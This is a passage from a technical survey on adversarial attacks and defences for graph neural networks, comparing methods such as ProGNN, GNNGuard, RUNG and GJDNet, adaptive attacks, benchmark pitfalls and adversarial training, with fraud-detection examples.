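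Four words appear in only one of the two example documents, so the documents' squared difference is 4 if we ignore the degrees. Two three-word documents with no word in common have a squared difference of 6. If only the first, second and last terms counted, the best weight for an existing link with squared difference $D$ would be $1 - \alpha/2 - \lambda D/4$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the link between the example documents would have a weight of 0.55, and a link between the documents with no word in common would have 0.35. These three terms can only weaken links, but the other two can also give weight to a missing link, so ProGNN could in principle restore some of the links an attacker removed.

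ProGNN alternates between updating the graph $S$ and training the GNN. It first moves $S$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, shrinks its singular values and entries, and sets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1. It then trains the GNN for a few steps on the new graph.

Jin and colleagues tested the defences against Metattack with changes equal to 25 per cent of the links. The table shows accuracy on the test nodes. The last row is a GCN with all links removed, a baseline that uses only node features.

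| | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 47.5% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.1% | 60.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| SVD-GCN | 80.6% | 52.1% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| ProGNN | 83.0% | 69.7% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| No links | 62.1% | 62.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On the attacked graphs, only ProGNN did better than the model without links. The other two defences recovered part of the loss on both graphs but still did worse than that model, by ten points for SVD-GCN on Cora and by less than two points in the other cases. When Jin and colleagues used only one of ProGNN's terms at a time on Cora and Citeseer, the sum of singular values helped most.

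ProGNN needs far more computing than Jaccard-GCN. It learns a table with a number for every pair of nodes, and it repeats a singular value decomposition each time it updates the graph. The time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The table also covers only the nodes present in training, so a bank would have to extend it or learn it again to include a new customer.

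### Giving suspicious links less weight

Other defences build the correction into message passing, so it also applies to nodes that arrive after training. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, compare the representations of linked nodes in every layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for lists with no overlap. The two three-word documents have a cosine similarity of 1/3. If $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between node $u$ and its neighbour $v$, and $N$ is the number of neighbours with a similarity other than zero, then the neighbour's weight is

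$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}$$

and the node's own weight is $1/(N+1)$. Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A plain average would give each of them a weight of 0.25, while GNNGuard gives them 0.375, 0.31 and 0.06. A small learned function then sets the weights of the most suspicious links to zero. Each layer also keeps part of the weights from the layer before, which stops the graph from changing abruptly between layers.

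In one test, Nettack added four false citations between a paper on peer-to-peer networks and papers on artificial intelligence. A GIN retrained on the changed graph put the paper in the wrong field, but the same GIN with GNNGuard classified it correctly. On 40 Cora papers under direct attack, a GCN classified 25 per cent correctly, SVD-GCN 47.5 per cent, Jaccard-GCN 52.5 per cent and GNNGuard 70.5 per cent. GNNGuard's running time grows in proportion to the number of links, as an ordinary GNN's does.

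According to *DefenseVGAE* (2020), RGCN represents each node in the hidden layers by a bell-shaped distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers, and gives less weight to neighbours whose distributions have a wide spread, or variance. The idea is that an attack will mostly increase the spread and so reduce its own influence. RGCN did poorly in later tests. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it classified 50.5 per cent of the test papers correctly on the attacked Cora graph, three points more than a GCN, but on PubMed it was 7.5 points worse. It also did worse than the undefended GCN on the 40 Cora papers used by Zhang and Zitnik, who suggest that the distributions can't compensate for the damage when all the false links touch the same node.

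Soft-Median comes from the 2021 study that introduced PR-BCD. It computes the median $m$ of the neighbours' values and then takes a weighted average, in which a neighbour with value $x$ has the weight $e^{-\beta|x-m|}$. Unlike the median itself, this average changes smoothly with every input, so a network can train through it. In the earlier example, the inputs −0.5, 1, 1 and −6 have a median of 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the first three inputs have a weight of 0.47 each and the extreme one 0.002. The result is 0.49, almost the 0.5 that the target scored before the attack. Like the median, Soft-Median is weak against a few plausible neighbours. When the attacker instead adds two ordinary shops at −1, the median moves to −0.5 and the result is −0.48, which is worse than the plain average of −0.1.

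A further weakness is that many odd links together can still move the result. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* explains this by comparing how strongly each link pulls a node towards its neighbour. The pull is the link's weight multiplied by the difference $y$ between the two representations. In a GCN the pull grows with the difference. Soft-Median and similar methods approximately give each link a weight of $1/y$, so every link pulls equally hard, and ten false links pull ten times as hard as one. The paper's own network, RUNG, instead uses the weight

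$$W = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. The pull is then $1 - y/\gamma$, which falls to zero when the difference reaches $\gamma$. The table uses $\gamma = 3$ and leaves out constant factors.

| Difference between the nodes | Pull in a GCN | Pull with weight $1/y$ | Pull in RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
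| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

RUNG passes each node's features through an MLP and then averages over neighbours ten times, mixing in the node's original representation each time. In the paper's tests against informed attackers, it was the most accurate GNN at every budget. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more false links but also more genuine ones, so the researchers chose a setting that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

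GRAND aims to make each prediction depend less on any single neighbour, rather than looking for suspicious links. During training it randomly drops the features of some nodes and teaches the model to give similar predictions for the different random versions.

### The cost on a clean graph

Most graphs are not under attack most of the time, so a defence should not make ordinary predictions much worse. The table compares the clean accuracy of each defence with that of a plain GCN. All the figures except SVD-GCN's come from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, where a GCN classified 85.0 per cent of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly. That comparison did not include SVD-GCN, whose figure comes from Jin and colleagues' tests on Cora.

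| | Change in clean accuracy | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | −1.3 points | One check of each link before training |
| SVD-GCN | −2.9 points | One decomposition, then a full table of pairs |
| ProGNN | +0.6 points | Repeated decompositions of a full table |
| GNNGuard | −1.9 points | Similarity of every linked pair in each layer |
| RGCN | +0.7 points | A variance for each hidden number |
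| Soft-Median | 0.0 points | A median at each node |
| RUNG | −0.4 points | New link weights in each of ten rounds |
| GRAND | +1.1 points | Several random versions in training |

Several of these differences are about as large as the variation between random data splits, which was 0.4 to 0.7 points for most models. Most defences therefore lose little clean accuracy on citation graphs. The differences in computing time matter more, especially between methods that process only existing links and those that need a full table.

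### When honest links join unlike nodes

Citation graphs fit the premise behind these defences well, because papers usually cite work on the same topic, and Jin and colleagues found that Metattack tends to link papers with very different features. Filtering depends on both patterns. If genuine links also join dissimilar nodes, deleting such links removes useful information.

Similarity filters are much less suited to fraud graphs, because fraudsters often disguise themselves by dealing with honest users. A filter might delete these links, but it would also delete honest new customers' payments to well-established shops, which look the same. A fraudster can also copy an honest customer's profile, so that the false links join similar nodes and pass the filter.

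RUNG could also fail in the way described earlier for CARE-GNN, where a filter that compared the accounts' raw values would keep the shops and drop the fraudulent partners. With $\gamma = 1.5$, RUNG would give those partners no weight. RUNG compares representations learned from labelled examples rather than raw values, which may reduce the problem, but the paper's tests are mainly on homophilous graphs.

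This limitation was also the main concern in the NeurIPS review of *GNNGuard* (2020). Zhang and Zitnik responded with a version that compares nodes by their positions in the graph instead of their features, using measures such as the number of triangles each node belongs to. They tested it on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which small house-shaped groups were attached to a ring and a node's class was its position in the shape. Nettack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4 to 38.5 per cent, and the modified GNNGuard raised it to 71.5 per cent. However, the measure of similarity exactly matched how the classes were defined, whereas a bank wouldn't know in advance which kind of similarity separates fraudsters from honest customers.

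Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *GJDNet* that attacks on heterophilous graphs tend to link nodes with similar features, unlike attacks on citation graphs. A filter like Jaccard-GCN would keep those links. But attackers may not always do this. In tests by Zhu and colleagues that allowed one change per target, the attack linked nodes that the GCN had put in different classes, even on graphs that were not homophilous.

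### Designs for both kinds of graph

GJDNet converts each node's features into three shorter lists of numbers, each of which can capture a different reason for a link. Within each list, it measures the cosine similarity between a node and its neighbours, and drops neighbours whose similarity is far above or below the typical value for that node. The typical value is the average, or the median when a few very low similarities distort the average. GJDNet therefore doesn't need a fixed rule about whether neighbours should be alike.

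Suppose a node has six neighbours with a similarity of 0.7 and a seventh with −0.3. The seventh lowers the average to 0.56 but leaves the median at 0.7, which is why GJDNet uses the median. With a tolerance of 0.8, it drops the seventh neighbour, whose similarity is 1.0 from the median. In a heterophilous graph, where most neighbours might have a similarity near −0.3, the same rule would drop an unusually similar one.

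This rule needs enough neighbours to show what is typical, so GJDNet turns it off for nodes with few links. On Cora, where the average paper has only about four links, the best setting turned it off for nodes with fewer than seven. The rule therefore probably does not apply to most Cora nodes, which are the easiest to attack. Removing it still lowered accuracy under a mild attack, from 85.5 to 83.5 per cent on Cora and from 59.3 to 51.2 per cent on Wisconsin, a small heterophilous graph of web pages.

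GJDNet divides the weight of each link that passes the filter among the three lists, so a false link that resembles a genuine one in only one respect mainly affects one list. It also changes the final classification by drawing a sphere around the average representation of each class. Each sphere is large enough to include all the labelled nodes of its class. GJDNet assigns a node to the nearest class whose sphere contains it, and if no sphere does, it rejects the node without assigning it a class. With 5 per cent of the links changed, it rejected between 46 and 78 per cent of the manipulated test nodes, depending on the graph. This measure doesn't count rejected honest nodes, which a bank would have to review by hand.

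Cui and colleagues tested the model with Min-Max, an attack that changes links anywhere in the graph to raise the overall error. The table shows accuracy on the clean graph and after changes equal to 25 per cent of the links. The first two graphs are homophilous and the last three heterophilous. SimPGCN is an earlier defence that adds a second graph linking nodes with similar features.

| | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
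|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 82.9 → 75.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 86.1 → 62.7 | 87.5 → 77.1 | 88.2 → 68.0 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 53.8 | 66.7 → 60.5 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 60.9 → 56.2 | 61.4 → 57.2 |
| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 28.2 → 26.0 | 27.9 → 26.1 | 33.4 → 28.6 |

GJDNet had the highest accuracy in every row except PubMed under attack. SimPGCN did better there, probably because its second graph depends only on features, so an attacker who changes links can't alter it. Jaccard-GCN also beat the plain GCN on the heterophilous graphs, even though its premise doesn't suit them. A GCN uses the links in those graphs badly, so deleting some of them may help whether or not they are false.

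GJDNet's advantage on the heterophilous graphs comes from its higher accuracy on clean data. It was not more stable under attack, losing 6.2 points on Texas and 4.8 on Actor, compared with 4.9 and 1.2 for the GCN. Cui and colleagues don't compare it with a feature-only baseline, which often beats GNNs on such graphs. On PubMed, GJDNet's accuracy had already fallen to 79.7 per cent with 10 per cent of the links changed, while the model without links in Jin and colleagues' tests reached 84.1 per cent. The two studies may have split the data differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the links did more harm than good.

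The attack was also mild on Cora, where it left the GCN with an accuracy of 73.9 per cent. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Metattack with the same budget reduced it to 47.5 per cent. The GJDNet study did not test any attack designed to defeat GJDNet. GJDNet is slower than a GCN, but its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. Cui and colleagues also found SVD-GCN among the fastest methods they timed, so its full table may be a problem mainly on larger graphs.

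*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is also designed not to assume that neighbours are alike. Its network calculates the weight of each link from the features of both nodes with a learned function, so training can give a dissimilar neighbour a high weight if such neighbours help to predict the class. Another part of the network estimates a probability $P$ that each link should change. It gives an existing link the weight $1-P$ and a missing one the weight $P$, so if $P$ is 0.3, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. During training, the model uses these weights in place of the observed graph, so that it learns to tolerate plausible changes to the links.

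## Do those defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the results in the previous section come from attacks designed for a different model. Researchers usually compute false links that mislead a plain GCN, or Nettack's linear version of one, and then run the defence on the changed graph. This makes a defence such as Jaccard-GCN look better than it is, because many of the attacker's limited changes are links that the filter deletes. An attacker who added only links that pass the filter would get all of them through to the GCN, which is no harder to mislead than it was without the filter.

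Researchers who study image classifiers had already made this mistake. Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting manipulated images in 2017, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Those seven had worked mainly by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so the harmful changes still existed but were harder to find. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues recalled this history in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and tested whether graph defences had the same weakness.

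### How to adapt an attack

They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They sorted the defences by method and picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind, before running any experiments. Their general procedure has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and which part of it stops false links.
2. Try cheap attacks, such as reusing a graph that misled a similar model, or testing every possible link near the target and keeping the most harmful one.
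3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. For poisoning, follow the gradient through training, as Metattack does.
4. If part of the defence blocks the gradient, replace or remove that part during the search.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to causing an error.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size.

The fourth step does not weaken the defence in the final test, which always uses the complete defence. The step matters most for defences with a hard cut-off. GNNGuard, for example, removes links between nodes whose similarity is below 0.1. A small change in the weight of a removed link has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that link is zero and cannot guide the search.

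SVD-GCN needed a more mathematical approach. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, and the gradients of that calculation are very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated its effect on a set of link changes $\delta A$ by

$$\text{LR}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LR}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_k v_k v_k^{\top}$$

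where LR is the simplification and the $v_k$ are the lists of numbers that define the patterns it keeps. $P_{ii}$ is the share of a change at node $i$ that survives, so $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a false link between $i$ and $j$ gets through.

Suppose two of the strongest patterns come from a shop with 100 customers who have dealt with nobody else. $P$ is 1 for the shop and 0.01 for each customer. If a false link joins the shop to an account that plays no part in any strong pattern, $W$ is 0.5, so about half of the link survives. If it joins two such accounts, $W$ is zero and the link disappears. An informed attacker therefore links to hubs. Nettack has little reason to do this against a GCN, because the degree normalisation gives a hub's value a low weight.

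The table shows how the search changed for each defence and what the strongest attacks then looked like.

| Defence | Change made for the search | Strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Considered only links that pass the filter | Joined different classes as often as attacks on a GCN |
| SVD-GCN | Used the approximation above | Linked nodes with very many links |
| ProGNN | Left out the singular-value term and attacked several trained copies | Also misled many other defences |
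| GNNGuard | Let gradients past the similarity cut-off | Linked very similar nodes and deleted more links |
| RGCN | Adjusted one numerical setting | Joined nodes at least as dissimilar as in attacks on a GCN |
| GRAND | Used one random version per training round, and the same random numbers each time | Deleted more links |
| Soft-Median | Compared each node with all others, not only its neighbours | Deleted more links, and linked similar nodes when attacking one target |

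A first version of the attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and breaking SVD-GCN took about three days. ProGNN took more trial and error. The first attacks on it worked only if the retrained model started from the same random numbers as the attacker's copy, so the final attack targets several copies.

### What the seven defences were worth

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested all seven defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using evasion and poisoning attacks on both the whole test set and single nodes. They also retuned most of the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so poor settings cannot explain the results.

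SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy fell to 24 per cent when the attacker changed 2.5 per cent of the links in Cora-ML (about 125) before training, and to 9 per cent when the attacker changed 5 per cent after training. Guessing among the seven classes of papers would give about 14 per cent. Entezari and colleagues had tried an informed attack on their own method, but it did much less damage, even though it could use fractional links throughout the matrix.

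Almost half of the seven defences did worse than an undefended GCN against the strongest attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others did about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. The results also depended on the graph. GRAND looked like a good choice on Citeseer but was weaker on Cora-ML.

To compare models across budgets, the study measures how much accuracy the links still add under attack. If $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy when the attacker changes a share $b$ of the links, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a feature-only model, the score is proportional to

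$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Beyond that point, the owner would do better to discard the links. Suppose a model starts at 80 per cent and falls steadily to a feature-only accuracy of 60 per cent when 10 per cent of the links have changed. The area is 10 × 20 / 2 = 100. If a better attack brings the model down to 60 per cent with only 6 per cent of the links changed, the area is 60, which is 40 per cent smaller.

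On average, adaptive attacks in the study also lowered this score, or a similar one for attacks on single nodes, by 40 per cent compared with attacks computed on a GCN. This doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points.

The comparison with the GCN may overstate the defences' robustness. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, while each adapted attack was new, so a better one might lower the defences' scores further. However, Cora-ML and Citeseer are small citation graphs, and most of the defences could not run on much larger ones. In one test on a citation graph of 169,000 papers, Mujkanovic and colleagues used a variant of Jaccard-GCN that filters by cosine similarity. It did somewhat better than a plain GCN against an attack that ignored the filter, but slightly worse against one that accounted for it.

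### A unit test, and its limits

The study also provides a collection of changed graphs that anyone can use to test a new defence. If one of these graphs defeats the defence, its designers know the defence fails without having to develop their own attack. Passing is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model damaged it more than any attack borrowed from another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the collection had left out the graphs made specifically for it.

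*GPromptShield* (2026) describes a defence for graph prompt tuning, in which small learned additions adapt a pre-trained model to a new task. It reports a test on about 2,700 graphs, with attack budgets (the share of links an attacker may change) from 0 to 15 per cent. None of those graphs was designed to defeat GPromptShield, so the test can't replace an adaptive attack on it.

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* compared earlier defences under adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes. Only Soft-Median and two similar designs, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, clearly beat a plain GCN, and even they did worse than a feature-only model when the attacker could change more links. The evidence that RUNG, the defence the paper proposes, does better under adaptive attack still comes mainly from its designers.

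*RGDM* (2026) trains a model on a graph with added synthetic structures. In its test, the informed attacker ran Metattack on the augmented graph and could change 25 per cent of the links. The defence still helped, but the paper limits that conclusion to the attacks and budget tested. A stronger attack might do more damage, since Meta-PGD was often slightly more effective than Metattack in the 2022 study. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) also considers two attackers, one who knows only the data and labels and another who knows every detail of the defence.

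Adaptive tests are more common than they were in 2022, but not universal, as GJDNet shows. Their results depend on how good the attack's search is, as EvA's advantage over PR-BCD showed.

### Why a later benchmark looks more encouraging

Some of the same defences did much better in a 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. They ran seven attacks that could each change one link per target. The table gives the lowest and highest share of targets that these attacks made each model misclassify after it was trained on the clean graph.

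| | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13–32% | 6–8% |
| CiteSeer | 15–35% | 3–5% |
| PubMed | 11–36% | 3–7% |

GNNGuard was the best defence on these three graphs. Its error rate, averaged over evasion and poisoning, rose from 5.5 per cent with one changed link to 17.6 per cent with five.

These results don't contradict the 2022 study, because GNNGuard can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about it and poorly against one who does. Ngo and colleagues assume that neither side knows the other's method, and most of their attacks choose links that would mislead a GCN. On a citation graph, such a link usually joins dissimilar papers, the kind GNNGuard is designed to detect. In the 2022 study, the attacker knew about the similarity check and linked the target to nodes that resembled it.

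The benchmark includes one attack that works directly on the defended model, a version of PR-BCD, but only against ElasticGNN and RGCN. It did about as much damage as the version computed on a GCN. With one changed link on Cora, the direct version misled RGCN on 28 per cent of targets and the GCN version on 32 per cent. Direct access to a model evidently isn't enough if the search is poor. The comparison is also weak evidence about GNNGuard, whose cut-off blocks gradients unless the attacker works around it.

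A defence can also have a low error rate and still be useless. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard removed every link, and its error rate was zero against every attack and budget. A model that uses only node features would also score zero. The error rate excludes nodes the defence misclassified before the attack, so judging a defence also requires its clean accuracy.

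### Which nodes the attacker is asked to mislead

Many studies choose targets as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack, partly by the model's confidence and partly at random. On a sparse graph like Cora, few targets chosen this way have many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. On undefended models, this selection lowered the attacks' success rate by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed.

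Averaged over three strong attacks and four undefended models, the error rate on Cora fell from 88 per cent for nodes with one link to 61 per cent for nodes with five and 31 per cent for nodes with ten. A study that targets nodes with few links will therefore make its attack look stronger, and GNNs in general more fragile, than they would be on a payment network with many well-connected accounts.

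Mujkanovic and colleagues, however, found that attacks succeeded about equally often on nodes of low and high degree. They had set the budget in proportion to the target's degree, so an attacker could change one link at a node with one link and five at a node with five. In the plain-average example, the number of shops needed also grew in proportion to the number of fraudulent neighbours. Well-connected nodes are safer only if each change costs the attacker money, as it does for a fraudster who makes real payments.

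Large budgets raise another problem, since enough new links may change the correct answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined this with artificial graphs generated by a known rule, so the evidence that links provided for a node's class could be calculated. In one setting where the links mattered, Nettack's usual budget, the target's degree plus two, was enough to change the correct answer for 99.4 per cent of targets. A model that kept its old answer for those targets would count as robust in a standard test, although it had ignored good evidence.

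Fraud is different, because a fraudster who pays more shops is still a fraudster and the label stays correct. But if the remaining evidence favours the wrong label, no classifier that relies on the same features and links can be expected to recover the correct one. So some failures at very large budgets are not flaws in the defence.

### How well the attacked model was tuned

A company would normally try several settings for its model and keep the one that does best on validation data. Many studies of attacks instead use one fixed setting. When Ngo and colleagues compared the two approaches, the success rate of individual attacks changed by −16 to +19 points, and the average size of the change was 5 points. The tuned models were generally easier to mislead on Cora and CiteSeer, but some were harder to mislead on PubMed.

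Tuning can also decide whether a defence appears to help at all. In the 2022 study, better settings made both the plain GCN and most of the defences considerably more robust without lowering accuracy on clean data. A researcher who tunes a new defence but compares it with a GCN at its default settings could therefore credit the defence with a gain that tuning alone would have produced. When tuning, Ngo and colleagues chose the settings with the best accuracy on clean data, as an owner who wasn't expecting an attack would, while Mujkanovic and colleagues chose settings that also held up under attack.

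### A nearly random attack

Ngo and colleagues included a very simple attack, L¹D-RND, as a check on the others. It needs no surrogate model or gradients. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours, adds each one's features to those of its own neighbours, and cuts the link to the one with the largest total.

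This attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on the citation graphs, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Against GRAND, it was the strongest in 26 of 30 tests. It was also much faster than Nettack, taking 0.2 seconds to choose one link for each of 50 Cora targets, compared with about 20 seconds.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that links to hubs do particular harm and that existing defences are designed for more calculated attacks. The result also shows that optimised attacks gain little from optimisation when they rely on the wrong model. Since a nearly random attack did more damage than six optimised ones, surviving the optimised ones is not a demanding test of a defence.

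### Matching the test to the threat

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, argue that real attackers usually cannot see the model and attack only after its owner has trained it. They consider adding new nodes more realistic than changing existing links. A fraudster who opens accounts to get past a bank's detector would be this kind of attacker. A suitable test would add accounts chosen with a surrogate model and use customers that the detector has not seen in training. In a 2020 competition on a large academic graph, the test nodes were part of the training graph, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones, which a bank can't do with new customers.

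If the bank trains on its own recent records, the test also has to include poisoning, with the model retrained on the changed graph.

Neither test covers an attacker who learns how the defence works. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except the key is public. A graph defence has no key, and its method may be in a published paper or known to a former employee. An attacker who knows only the method still knows less than those in the 2022 study, who also had the trained weights, the whole graph and the labels. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, fraud gangs that knew the type of detector gained little from that knowledge, though they didn't know the detector's weights.

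A model's failure against a fully informed attacker therefore doesn't show that a real fraudster could defeat it. Withstanding such an attacker is more informative, because the model will probably also withstand one who knows less.

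## Does training on manipulated graphs help?

The defences covered so far change how a network treats its links, whereas adversarial training changes the data it learns from. An informed attacker repeatedly manipulates the training graph, and the network learns to give the right answers anyway. Researchers have relied on this method for image classifiers for years, and it also helped in the tests on payments and network traffic described earlier. But early results on standard graph datasets were disappointing, and some of the apparent successes were mostly due to other factors.

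### An attacker inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make few errors on the clean graph. Adversarial training looks for weights that make few errors on the worst graph the attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains every graph within the attacker's budget, and $\ell$ measures the error on each of the $m$ labelled nodes. The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is training. Nobody can solve the whole problem exactly, so the two sides take turns. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, run each round as follows:

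1. Start from the clean training graph and attack the current model with 20 gradient steps, changing up to 20 per cent of the links.
2. Measure the model's error on the labelled nodes of the changed graph, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
3. Attack the new model on a separate set of validation nodes, and save the weights if the error is the lowest so far.
4. Discard the changed graphs and return to step 1.

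The first ten rounds use the clean graph, and training stops after 200 rounds without improvement. Each round needs about 40 attack steps and therefore takes far more computation than a round of ordinary training.

Suppose a model scores an account as $\gamma_0$ times its own value plus $\gamma_1$ times the average of its neighbours, with both weights starting at 1. The target from the earlier examples is fraudulent, with a value of −0.5 and two partners at 1, so it scores 0.5 and the model flags it. The attacker adds two shops at −1, which lowers the neighbours' average to 0 and the score to −0.5, so the model no longer flags the account. Training on this changed graph adjusts the weights to raise the score. Changing $\gamma_1$ has no effect because the neighbours' average is 0, so the training step only lowers $\gamma_0$, because the account's own value is negative. If the attacker had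 added four shops, the average would be −1/3, and training would lower $\gamma_1$ as well. Training against an attacker with a large budget therefore pushes the model towards ignoring an account's neighbours.

### Remembering the clean graph

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the PGD attack, also trained GCNs this way in 2019 and reported that this made them more robust. They used the standard transductive setting, in which the training graph already contains the test nodes and their true links. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training on graphs, all in this setting, and show that the setting allows a trivial solution.

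Any trained GNN could store a copy of the clean graph and use it in place of any changed graph it receives. Its predictions would never change, so its accuracy under attack would equal its accuracy on the clean graph, whatever the attacker's budget. No model can be more accurate under attack than on the clean graph, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing. If the original GNN is the most accurate one on the clean graph, the version with the stored copy is therefore an optimal solution to the min-max problem. It would be useless to a bank, however, because it ignores every genuine new payment.

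Training can find a similar solution without anyone programming it. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible network on Cora against an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph had links. The network's accuracy was 82.0 per cent on the clean graph and 81.4 per cent after a PR-BCD attack of that size, so the links barely affected its predictions. Kipf and Welling's feature-only model had reached only 55.1 per cent on Cora. The network did better because it had memorised which class went with each paper's words.

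It learned those classes through self-training, a common way to make up for scarce labels. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts the classes of the others, and a second model then trains on both the real and the predicted labels. In the transductive setting, the predicted labels include those of the test nodes, which the first model predicts from the clean graph. Self-training also accounted for most of the robustness that Xu and colleagues' approach had seemed to give a GCN. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the GCN less robust.

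### Making the method work

Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them, with their links, only after training. Self-training then gives the model no information about the test nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that a model could still use its memory to undo a false link between two nodes it saw in training. Their EvA attack therefore changes only links that touch at least one node under attack.

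They also replaced the GCN, whose propagation is fixed, with networks that can learn how to use their neighbours. One of them, GPRGNN, first passes each node's features through an MLP, which gives a table $H$, and then computes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H$$

where the trained number $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of information from $k$ steps away. With $\gamma_0 = 1$ and the rest at zero, the links drop out and only the MLP remains. Training can settle anywhere between that and heavy use of the graph, as in the small example with $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$.

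The last change was to limit how many links an attacker could change at each node. Earlier work had limited only the total number of changes. In Cora-ML, 5 per cent of the links is hundreds of changes, and most papers have fewer than three links, so an attacker could replace the whole neighbourhood of many papers. When GPRGNN was trained against such an attacker, it gave weight mainly to even numbers of steps, especially 0 and 2. Two steps often lead from a node to a neighbour and straight back, so the network was relying mostly on each node's own record.

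The new attack, LR-BCD, works like PR-BCD but also limits the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down. It sorts the candidate changes by estimated harm and accepts each one only if the total budget and both nodes' limits allow it. In the small example, the target has two links, so the attacker can add one shop. The neighbours' average is then 1/3 and the score is −0.17. The target still escapes, but training now raises $\gamma_1$ because the neighbours provide some evidence of fraud.

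The table shows accuracy after an LR-BCD attack on the test nodes with a total budget of 25 per cent of their links. The attacker knew the model in every case.

| | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| CiteSeer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
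| PubMed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

On these four graphs, the fully trained network was also 0.8 to 3.1 points more accurate than the GCN on clean data. A version of Soft-Median reached 61.5 per cent accuracy on CiteSeer under the same attack, nearly nine points less than the adversarially trained network.

Self-training alone provided more than half of GPRGNN's gain on Cora and CiteSeer, about half on Cora-ML and over a third on PubMed. Adversarial training added another 2 to 13 points. It added only 1 to 4 points for a GCN, which supports the view that fixed propagation was part of the earlier problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers (2024)* reports that graph transformers, which are also more flexible than a GCN, can learn robustness far better through adversarial training than classic message-passing networks can.

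On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages, the method also raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the same attack from 28.4 to 33.8 per cent, but it lowered clean accuracy from 40.0 to 37.8 per cent.

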